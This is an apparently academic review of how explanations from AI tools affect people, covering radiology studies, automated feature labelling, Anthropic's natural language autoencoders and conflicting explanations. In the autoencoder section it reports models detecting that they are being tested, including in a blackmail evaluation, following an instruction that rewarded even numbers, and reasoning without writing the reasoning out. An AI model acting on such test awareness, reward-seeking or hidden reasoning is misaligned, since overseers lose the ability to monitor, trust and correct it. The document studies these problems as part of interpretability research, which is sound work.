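The card clearly increased checking. Han and colleagues don't claim that it improved decisions, and a five-point difference in a study of this size is weak evidence that it did. Still, it is one of the few clinical explanations that directed more attention to the patient's image when the advice was wrong. Like the line through the maze, it gave people something to check. There was no model, so the card didn't explain how one had reached its answer.

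Clinicians can still focus on the image when an AI has written a report. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), doctors with different levels of experience worked faster when they received chest X-ray reports that an AI had already filled in, and they looked more at the X-ray than at the report.

### From test sets to patients

All of the reader experiments above took place outside live care, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The veterinary radiologists saw one image per dog, without the additional images and medical history they would normally have. Some online studies were even less like working in a hospital reading room. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiographers and students, reports lower accuracy than expected and notes that participants viewed the images on their own devices. Other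 specialties have less evidence. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong advice during a live ultrasound scan.

To learn how people respond to AI errors, researchers also have to include far more of them than a hospital would tolerate, which makes the headline figures easy to misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 women in a screening programme have cancer and the AI misses six of the cancers. If readers' detection of those six fell from 71% to 39%, as in the British experiment, they would miss about two more cancers. Detection of the 54 that the AI marked would have to rise by just under four percentage points to make up for this. In the experiment itself, where the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, detection of the other 26 would have to rise by about 17 points to offset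 the same drop. Patients overall can therefore benefit even when readers detect far fewer of the cancers the AI misses, though the women with those cancers do not.

Trials in real screening programmes have mostly tested whether AI can safely take over some of the reading. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which the double-reading study describes, AI replaced the second radiologist. This halved the number of independent human readings and found about as many cancers, but 38% more cases went to a further discussion to settle disagreements. The result is reassuring about AI as an independent reader, but we can learn little from it about how explanations affect radiologists, because the trial did not compare different explanations or none.

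We therefore don't know whether explanations have harmed or protected patients. The experiments show that harm could plausibly occur when a clinician accepts a wrong diagnosis that a heat map or a fluent paragraph seems to support, but they don't show how often this happens or how often a colleague or a later test catches the error. Experience with CAD is a reason not to assume that explanations help patients. American hospitals adopted CAD widely and insurers paid for it, but, as Pesapane recounts, later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

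## Do ready-made labels mislead people who study language models?

Clinicians use explanations to judge individual cases, whereas researchers who study language models want to know how the model works, which is closer to what Kaur and colleagues meant by understanding. Researchers' tools now often attach a short written label to each part of the model, so researchers may read an interpretation before seeing any evidence for it.

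A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. To find patterns in these lists, researchers train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation from a small number of recurring components. These components are called features, though here the word means a pattern inside the model, not an input such as a patient's age. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that nothing in the training makes the features meaningful to people, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one represents.

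### How software writes a label

An autoencoder can have millions of features, far too many for people to examine by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* therefore presents an open-source system in which language models write the labels and other tests score them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar procedure in detail:

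1. Run the model on a large collection of documents and record how strongly each document activates the feature at its peak.
2. Sort the documents into bands by strength, with a separate band for those that don't activate the feature.
3. Take ten documents from across the bands, cut each one down to a snippet around its most active token, and highlight the active tokens.
4. Ask a language model to describe the feature in 20 words or fewer.
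5. Give a language model this description and 50 other documents, and ask it to guess each document's band. The label's score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true bands.

Simpler procedures skip the bands and use only the texts that activate the feature most, which is risky. Suppose that 1,000 texts in a collection activate a feature, and that a language model reads the 20 that activate it most and proposes the label "bank robbery".

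| Strength (0 to 10) | Texts | Typical text | Texts about bank robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | "The gang emptied the vault" | 19 |
| 4 to 8 | 180 | "She withdrew her savings" | 18 |
| Below 4 | 800 | "The branch closes at five" | 8 |

The label "bank robbery" fits 95% of the texts that activate the feature most strongly, but only 4.5% of all the texts that activate it. The feature seems to respond to banks in general, so a researcher who saw this label when a customer asked about opening hours might wrongly conclude that the model had treated the question as a sign of a crime.

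A test that took its active texts only from the strongest ones would miss the mistake. If the 20 strongest texts were mixed with 20 inactive ones, the label would sort 39 of the 40 correctly. If the 20 active texts were instead chosen at random, it would sort only about 21 of the 40 correctly, hardly better than guessing. Sampling from every band, as the text-detector study did, largely solves this problem.

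It doesn't solve another problem, which is that a label can score well even if it captures only something correlated with what a neuron does. Šekrst and Geld recount that OpenAI researchers gave this warning when they first automated this kind of labelling in 2023, for neurons in GPT-2. Suppose all the newspaper articles in a collection are about banks and nothing else in it is. A feature that responds to newspaper style could then be labelled "banks", and the label could score well until someone tested it on newspaper articles about other subjects. The COVID-19 classifiers relied on the same kind of coincidence, between a diagnosis and the source of an image.

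### The neuron with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how heavily a neuron's label can depend on the collection of sentences used to choose it. BERT is an early language model from Google. The researchers recorded the activation, a list of numbers, that BERT's final layer produced for each of about 625,000 sentences. They then chose individual neurons, each corresponding to one number in the list, and read the ten sentences that activated each neuron most.

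Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret within any one collection of text, but the interpretation depended on the collection. Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they showed characters handling objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these collections could have labeled the neuron confidently and had no reason to doubt the label.

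To find out how common this was, the researchers had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (a mix of all the neurons in arbitrary proportions), and some contained sentences picked at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
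|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons did, so being easy to label is poor evidence that something is a real unit of the model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the illusion to BERT representing similar sentences with similar numbers. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours, so they share a topic even if the direction has little to do with it. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ between collections. Some patterns probably came from the annotators, whose averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

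For 1.9% of the word-neuron pairs the researchers tested, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose, and this held in all four of their collections. That is far more pairs than chance would produce, so some of the structure was real, but a list of top sentences is a bad way to find it.

These annotators read the evidence without a ready-made label and formed their own interpretations, as Kaur and colleagues would recommend, but they still saw patterns that disappeared in another collection. Reading sentences from a second collection would have helped them more than a delay. The result also gives some support to the argument in *Emergent, not Immanent* (Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji, 2026) that interpretations arise partly from the tools and people involved, rather than simply being found inside the model.

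The BERT study is old, and it examined neurons instead of the features that autoencoders find. More recent work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives more reason for optimism, even about neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons using their top passages, automated descriptions and lists of associated words. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Measuring detection tests a description better than judging whether it sounds plausible, because a neuron chosen for a bad reason should detect harmful text poorly.

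The lists of words came from the J-lens, a tool that reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that discards poor readouts and filters out spurious words. In their preliminary tests, this version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. But a researcher who sees only the filtered list can't tell how much noise the unfiltered list contained.

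### Turning activations into sentences

A feature's label stays the same wherever the feature appears, but Anthropic has also built a tool that writes a new description of the model's internal state at each token. Anthropic introduced the tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), partly because the outputs of earlier tools "don't speak for themselves".

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two adapted copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes four or five snippets of text. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the two together to make the recovered numbers match the originals. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

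fraction explained = 1 − (average error of the NLA ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activation)

The error is the squared distance between the original activation and the recovered one. If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the NLA gives an error of 3, the fraction explained is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic judges the text by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it, because nobody knows what an activation encodes and so the text can't be checked directly. Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction only shows that the text identifies the activation. "The patient in bed 12" identifies a patient without describing the illness, and "the man with pneumonia in bed 12" would lead a nurse to the right bed even if he had heart failure instead.

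The readable style comes from an earlier stage of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first taught the verbaliser to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. In some early runs without this stage, the text degenerated into nonsense while reconstruction improved. The descriptions therefore sound plausible partly because the researchers trained the verbaliser to write that way, so their plausibility is only weak evidence that they are faithful.

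### How far the descriptions can be trusted

Some claims in an NLA's text are easy to check because they concern the passage the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims "at a substantial rate", and further training did not reduce the rate. Themes were more reliable than details. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but this difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

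These checks don't cover claims about what the model was thinking, which are usually the ones researchers care about. Researchers can test those claims by changing the model's internal state and seeing how its output changes. In an earlier Anthropic experiment that Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark, Claude Haiku 3.5 answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers replaced a feature labelled "Texas" with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the swap would probably not have produced that answer.

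Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar tests with NLAs. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's text at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

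In another test, the researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number. When they edited the NLA's text so that even numbers were "penalized" and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often. The researchers take this as evidence that the text had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state affected the answer, but say the edit could have worked like an extra instruction. The original state might have been a belief, a record of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain answers.

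Even so, an NLA's unprompted description can surprise researchers and start a useful investigation. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's text referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They confirmed their suspicion by looking at the data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

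A direct question might have been less informative. *LatentQA* describes a way to train a model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such tools and found that simple changes in wording shifted their scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction. The tools also confidently gave made-up answers. A researcher who asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian has already suggested a plausible answer.

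Researchers can also read too much into a missing label. The same team used NLAs to look for signs of test awareness in Opus 4.6. They found them in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model's written output never mentioned a test. But in an evaluation designed to elicit blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness than the model's written responses expressed, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. Anyone who took the absence of such signs as proof that the model was unaware of the test would make the same mistake that mammogram readers seem to have made when the AI left a cancer unmarked.

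Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic recommend reading the text for its themes and confirming any conclusion with another method. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for people to read. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

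The advice to confirm conclusions with a second method is hard to follow. An NLA's paragraph takes seconds to read, but tracing the model's computation with older methods takes a great deal of human effort for every prompt. The cost-benefit model from the maze experiments predicts that busy researchers will often accept the paragraph without checking it, especially if it sounds reasonable.

### Testing labels on researchers

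None of these studies varied whether or when a researcher saw a label. In Anthropic's main test of NLAs as auditing tools, the investigators were AI agents. They had to find the cause of misbehavior that a model had learned in training, and those with an NLA could succeed even without access to the training data. But when agents could search just the part of the data that contained the cause, they did well that way, and the NLA was "almost a distraction". This resembles what Kaur and colleagues fear for people, but people would still need to be tested.

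An experiment could use features whose effects the organisers had already established by intervention, as with the Texas feature. Half of the labels would be accurate, and the others, like "bank robbery", would fit only the strongest activations. One group of researchers would see each label together with the texts. A second would read the texts and write their own label before seeing the machine's. A third would read the texts for just as long before seeing the machine's label, but write nothing, which would separate the effect of the delay from the effect of committing to an answer. A fourth would never see the machine's label.

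Everyone would then predict which new texts activate the feature, including texts from an unfamiliar collection, and how suppressing the feature would change the model's output. These predictions would measure their understanding of the model more directly than their agreement with the label would.

The organisers should also vary the evidence, giving some people only the texts with the strongest activation and others a sample from every level. If early labels discourage reflection, people who read the texts before seeing a label should reject more of the bad labels. But if the BERT result also holds here, they may do so only when the sample is broad, because most people given just the ten strongest texts would probably write "bank robbery" too.

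## Can ambiguous or conflicting outputs help people understand a model?

A researcher who sees only the label "bank robbery" has little reason to look for a different one. Some designers would therefore show several interpretations at once, or contradictory explanations, hoping that having to make sense of them will make people think. But people may just choose the answer they like best.

### Four ways for an output to be unclear

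Suppose a model reads a chest X-ray and predicts a collapsed lung. Its heat map highlights an area that contains both the lung and a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition. The map is ambiguous because the model may have based its prediction on either one. Now suppose two explanation methods disagree, one highlighting the lung and the other the drain. Each map is easy to read alone, but they suggest different reasons for the prediction.

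Low confidence is different from ambiguity. "Collapsed lung, 55%" has only one reading, while a prediction made with 99% confidence can still come with an ambiguous map. Vague wording, such as "some changes in the chest may be relevant", is also different because it rules out almost nothing and gives the reader little to interpret.

These problems need different responses. A developer can test the ambiguous map by editing the drain out of the image and seeing whether the prediction changes. When methods disagree, the user needs to know what each one measures. A vague sentence needs rewriting, and a low score is a reason to examine the patient more closely.

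### The case for leaving the meaning open

Gaver, Beaver and Benford argued in *Ambiguity as a resource for design* (2003) that ambiguity can draw people into interpreting things for themselves. Designers of interactive products had usually treated it as a fault. The paper distinguishes ambiguity of information, of context and of a person's relationship to an object. Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal exhibited as a sculpture, is an example of ambiguity of context. Viewers can see what the object is, but its place in an exhibition makes them wonder how to interpret it.

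The argument is conceptual and draws on art, where taking *Fountain* as a joke isn't a mistake. But a radiologist is mistaken if they think the model recognised the lung when it actually recognised the drain.

Morreale and colleagues apply the idea to AI explanations. They want interfaces to show several explanations and highlight conflicts between them. Their example is an imaginary tool for a model that generates music from written requests. A musician sets up probes, small programs that test for concepts such as melody or rhythm in the model's internal numbers. The tool searches for passages where the probes give conflicting results. In one passage for strings, one probe confidently detects the main melody, another detects accompaniment and a third detects background texture. The musician listens to the passage and may redefine these concepts or invent new ones.

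This seems reasonable for music, since one line can be both melody and accompaniment, and the conflict may show that the musician's categories are too crude. But one of the probes might be inaccurate, and users couldn't tell that from the display alone.

Another of their examples is more like an experiment. A developer asks the model for a string quartet for a "sacred" ceremony, then changes the word to "religious" or removes one region's music from the training catalogue. If organs and choirs appear only when that region's music is included, the developer has learned something about where the model's associations with "sacred" come from. The differences are informative because the developer knows what changed between versions.

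Morreale and colleagues say that their framework is mainly conceptual and that they have not evaluated these designs.

### The case against

Weick's theory of sensemaking gives a reason to expect the opposite result. As Kaur and colleagues explain it, people who face too many possible meanings already have more information than they can handle. More detail often doesn't help them, because they need "values, priorities, and clarity about preferences" to decide which meaning matters. For example, a doctor with six charts about one diagnosis may benefit more from knowing which to read first than from getting a seventh.

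Kaur and colleagues criticize interpretability tools for presenting many kinds of information in no particular order and leaving users to explore. Users may choose among the resulting interpretations after careful thought, or their choice may be "entirely arbitrary".

People may also choose the explanation that suits them. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a social media platform removes two people's posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Sharon, a conservative who opposes vaccination, learns that the model considered the type of content, her previously flagged posts, the topic and her predicted political affiliation. She seizes on the last. Avery, a doctor who wants to share all the relevant facts, assumes the post was too graphic. Both stop looking for other reasons because they have found one they are comfortable with.

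Kaur and colleagues object only to some kinds of conflict, since they also want tools to show doctors similar patients with different diagnoses. That comparison is specific and raises an obvious question, whereas users looking at a screen full of unordered charts have to find the question themselves.

*Against Ambiguity* (Stacey and Eckert, 2003) describes how inadequate sketches caused severe communication problems in knitwear design. A sketch may not show which details are settled and which are provisional. Stacey and Eckert propose a consistent set of marks for uncertain and provisional parts. An interpretability tool could similarly state that its map can't separate the lung from the drain, so that users would know what was uncertain without having to discover it themselves.

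### How data scientists choose between explanations

Many data scientists already work with conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used tools such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where two explanations disagreed about whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against refusal.

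The researchers turned the interviewees' ideas of disagreement into measures. The simplest compares the most important features according to each method:

feature agreement = features that appear in both top-k lists ÷ k

If two methods each list five features and have three in common, their agreement score is 0.6. Stricter measures count a shared feature only if both methods give it the same rank, or if it pushes the prediction in the same direction in both.

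Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on several models. One was a neural network trained to reproduce the risk ratings of COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The network used only seven features, so any two top-five lists had to share at least three, which kept feature agreement at 0.6 or higher. But for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the full rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

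Some methods agreed consistently, but that is not always good evidence that they are right. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, so the two could easily share a mistake. This is a problem for Morreale and colleagues' suggestion that explanations gain credibility when different methods repeatedly agree.

Krishna and colleagues studied how people resolve these conflicts by showing 25 researchers and practitioners five pairs of charts. The two charts in each pair explained the same COMPAS prediction. Participants who thought the charts disagreed could choose either one or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and the Gradient × Input method in only 7.0% of those that involved it.

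About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's general merits, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another third or so, participants said that one chart fitted their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suited tabular data. Intuition is a poor test of faithfulness, but an odd chart led at least one participant to a useful suspicion. The participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and thought the underlying data might be biased.

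The survey gave participants no way to test the model, so they had to rely mostly on reputation and intuition. Their accounts of their own work are more informative. Of the fourteen who had encountered such disagreements on the job, seven used personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve the conflict. These 12 people make up the paper's prominent figure of 86% for those who used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do. Only the other two suggested measuring something, such as how well each explanation matched the model.

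### Conflicts that are only apparent

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a loan model gives one point for every £1,000 of income up to £50,000 and nothing beyond that, and the average applicant gets 30 points for income. An applicant who earns £80,000 gets 50 points. SHAP gives income a score of +20, because the applicant gets 20 points more than average. A gradient method gives it a score of zero, because a small rise in income would not change the applicant's points.

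Someone who knows what the methods measure can learn from the two scores together that income helped this applicant but earning more would not help further. Without that knowledge, a person may conclude that one tool is broken, or choose the one with the better reputation.

*XALIGN* (2026) presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, on the principle that disagreement between them helps people understand the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead makes agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training. That would spare users some confusion, but it could also remove a useful warning, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

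### One small network, 45,000 explanations

Sometimes there may be no single right explanation to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network on "exclusive or", a rule that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise gives 0. There are several ways to compute this, including:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

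Both formulas give the right answer for every input. A full explanation of the network has to include which steps the network carries out and which neurons carry out each step.

The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could search it exhaustively. They found 85 parts that could each do the whole task perfectly alone. Each part had an average of about 536 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543. When they instead started from two candidate formulas and looked for neurons that behaved accordingly, they found 159 more explanations, with perfect matches for both formulas. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another, and the field's usual tests could not determine which was right.

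Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations found by the first kind of search from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four tasks. Language models are far larger but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to say how serious the problem is for them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

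Morreale and colleagues cite this result in support of showing several interpretations. It shows that a tool that gives one confident explanation may be leaving out others that fit equally well. But nobody could use 45,543 explanations, and a person who compared a few of them could not choose between them by watching the network's answers, because they all predict the same answers. Still, Méloux and colleagues point out that an engineer who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works.

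### Showing people where the evidence conflicts

In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues tested whether a visible conflict makes people more careful. Some participants saw separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications, which agreed for half of the cars and conflicted for the rest. The researchers expected separate verdicts to help most when the two conflicted, because that is when a single verdict leaves out the most information.

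| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed: right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agreed: wrong advice rejected | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts conflicted: right advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts conflicted: wrong advice rejected | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Conflict between the two verdicts made almost no difference, but when people could see that the verdicts matched, they followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement was not a sign of accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

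People who ignored the conflict were not making a mistake, because it didn't predict errors in this experiment. Participants also got no feedback that could have shown them whether it did. The result can't show how people would respond to a conflict that did predict errors.

The display may also have made the conflict look settled. The AI's overall verdict was always on the screen, and with only two possible answers, it had to match the verdict based on either the photographs or the specifications. Participants therefore saw two of the three verdicts agree. Some also saw written explanations, but each supported its own verdict, and none explained why the photographs and specifications led to different ones.

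A second opinion had a stronger effect in an experiment on fake hotel reviews. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked people to judge whether each of 20 reviews was real, and analysed the answers of 178 participants. One group saw only an AI's prediction, and another also saw highlighted words that supported it. A third group saw the same prediction and highlights, plus a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it. The last group saw only the first model's prediction, with its evidence for and against that prediction.

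People who saw the second model's disagreement followed the first model's wrong predictions significantly less often than people who saw only the first model's supporting words. They also followed them less often than people who saw evidence for and against from the first model alone. This suggests that disagreement from a second model matters more than mixed evidence from one. But no group saw the second model's prediction without an explanation, so the disagreement alone may have been enough to produce the effect.

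Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not simply become less willing to follow good advice, but the evidence for that is weak. The first model was right on 12 of the 20 reviews (60%). If people had followed it 15 percentage points less often, whether it was right or wrong, they would have lost 9 points of accuracy on its right predictions and gained 6 on its wrong ones. That net loss of 3 points would be easy to miss with about 45 people in each group.

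The researchers also chose only reviews on which the two models disagreed, so the disagreement couldn't help people tell which predictions to doubt. Mishra and colleagues describe a similar result from Lu and colleagues, who found that a disagreeing second opinion reduced reliance whether or not the AI was right.

Both experiments measured people's decisions, not whether seeing a conflict helped them predict the model's behaviour or find a fault in it, so the claim that conflict improves understanding remains untested.

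### When a conflict is worth checking

Conflicting verdicts are a useful warning only if the AI is wrong more often when they occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI judges 100 cars and gets 15 wrong. Its verdict from the photographs conflicts with its verdict from the specifications on 20 cars, including eight of the 15 it gets wrong. The error rate is then 40% for those 20 cars and about 9% for the rest. In the real experiment, the error rate was 25% whether or not the verdicts conflicted, so checking the conflicting cases would have been no better than checking cars at random.

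Users can't work out these rates from a single case, but developers can measure them in advance. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what the conflict means for the AI's reliability. This would avoid falsely reassuring users when the verdicts agree, and users wouldn't have to guess whether a conflict matters. The researchers have not yet tested this approach.

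People who doubt an output also need a way to check it. In the fact-checking study that forms part of Sun's thesis, participants who reported relying less on the AI used the underlying documents more, while those who reported relying more on it used its explanations more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The study can't establish that distrust caused the checking, but the documents made checking possible. Participants judging the hotel reviews had no comparable source. They had some general tips for spotting fakes, but the highlighted words could not prove either model right.

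Some conflicts have no factual answer. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, while conflicting interests may call for negotiation. A string passage may be melody to one listener and accompaniment to another, so a tool can reasonably leave that choice to the musician. But whether a model relies on a chest drain is a fact about the model, so a display that leaves the question open helps only if someone can then test for that reliance.

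Users often can't investigate conflicting outputs themselves. If two charts show conflicting effects for a bankruptcy, a data scientist can change that entry and run the model again, but a loan applicant has to rely on the bank for an answer.

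## What can a tool offer instead of an immediate explanation?

Even users who can investigate a model may not have time to. Several researchers have therefore tried to change what people do with a tool's output, rather than only delaying that output or adding a second version of it.

### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always says which decision is right and then defends it. Prudence asks what the other person is planning and gives evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience to choose between them, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Yet an AI that recommends an answer and explains it works like Bluster. In Miller's view, making people wait for the recommendation or give their own answer first doesn't change that, because the AI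 still recommends an answer and defends it.

Miller proposes software that works more like Prudence, and calls it evaluative AI:

1. The tool highlights a few plausible options without recommending one.
2. The user picks an option to examine.
3. The tool shows the evidence for and against it.
4. The user examines other options in the same way, in any order, and decides.

Miller gives the example of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, which highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the tool shows the evidence for it (the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back) and against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour).

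The design draws on research into how experts think. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. An ordinary explanation supports the AI's conclusion, so it offers little help to a doctor who wants to test a different one.

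Evaluative AI also lets doctors concentrate on the patient, because it gives them evidence without a recommendation and so they don't have to judge the software too. That may well improve diagnoses. But Kaur and colleagues want people to understand the model, and a doctor could weigh the evidence sensibly without noticing that the software had derived it from a faulty pattern.

### What happened when people tried it

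Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people whether the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, were low, medium or high. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, so they didn't know which price band the evidence referred to. The last group saw the evidence for and against all three bands, with no prediction.

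| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence for all three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right predictions | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Evidence for all three bands helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. They agreed with right predictions about 22 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, compared with 8 points for people who saw the prediction. Just hiding the prediction did not help, because it reduced agreement with right and wrong predictions by similar amounts.

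The benefit depends on how accurate the model is. The researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a better model, showing them evidence for all three bands would lead to 6.6 fewer correct answers for every 100 predictions the model got right, and at most 20.6 more for every 100 it got wrong. The losses would outweigh the gains once the model was right more than about 76% of the time.

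People could also go wrong by following the evidence. One house was in the high band, but everyone chose "medium", where all the evidence was positive, and there was strong evidence against "high". In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) suggest having several models with different sources and styles of reasoning argue over the options. That might expose such errors if the models don't share them, but the paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the idea.

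A later experiment found no gain in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had no AI, some received a recommendation with or without extra information, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. The groups were about equally accurate, so the researchers looked at the kinds of mistakes people made, using two measures from signal detection theory:

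d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Here a hit is a correct "yes", a false alarm is an incorrect "yes", and Z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. d′ measures how well a person can tell the two cases apart, and c measures how much evidence they need before saying yes. Suppose one forensic analyst accepts 69% of true matches and 31% of false ones, and another accepts 84% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 1, but c is 0 for the first and −0.5 for the second, so the second needs less evidence to accept a match and will accuse more innocent people. If half of the matches are true, their accuracy is almost the same, at 69% and 67%.

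Compared with having no AI, a recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Letting people explore alternatives alongside a recommendation still lowered c by 0.21. Letting them explore alternatives without a recommendation lowered it by only 0.09, which could be due to chance.

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it wasn't necessarily harmful. The baseline for c was 1.16, meaning people were already very reluctant to say yes, and recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake does more harm. Exploring the evidence also took longer, 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone. Le and colleagues found no such slowdown, perhaps because their participants saw the evidence for all the options together.

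People may need the recommendation when time is short. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 clinicians on simulated emergencies involving injured children. They had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Compared with no AI, a display that organised the patient's information as it arrived did not clearly improve their decisions (odds ratio 1.26, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.98). Their decisions did improve when the display added a recommendation at the end (1.80, 1.21 to 2.70), although the difference between the two displays could have been due to chance. The study is only an indirect test of Miller's proposal, because the display did not set out evidence for and against each option.

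Many of these clinicians had already decided before the AI's recommendation appeared. One emergency doctor valued the AI's disagreement even when the AI was wrong, "because it forces me to stop and think". Others ignored the recommendations, and one surgeon found it unsettling when the AI disagreed.

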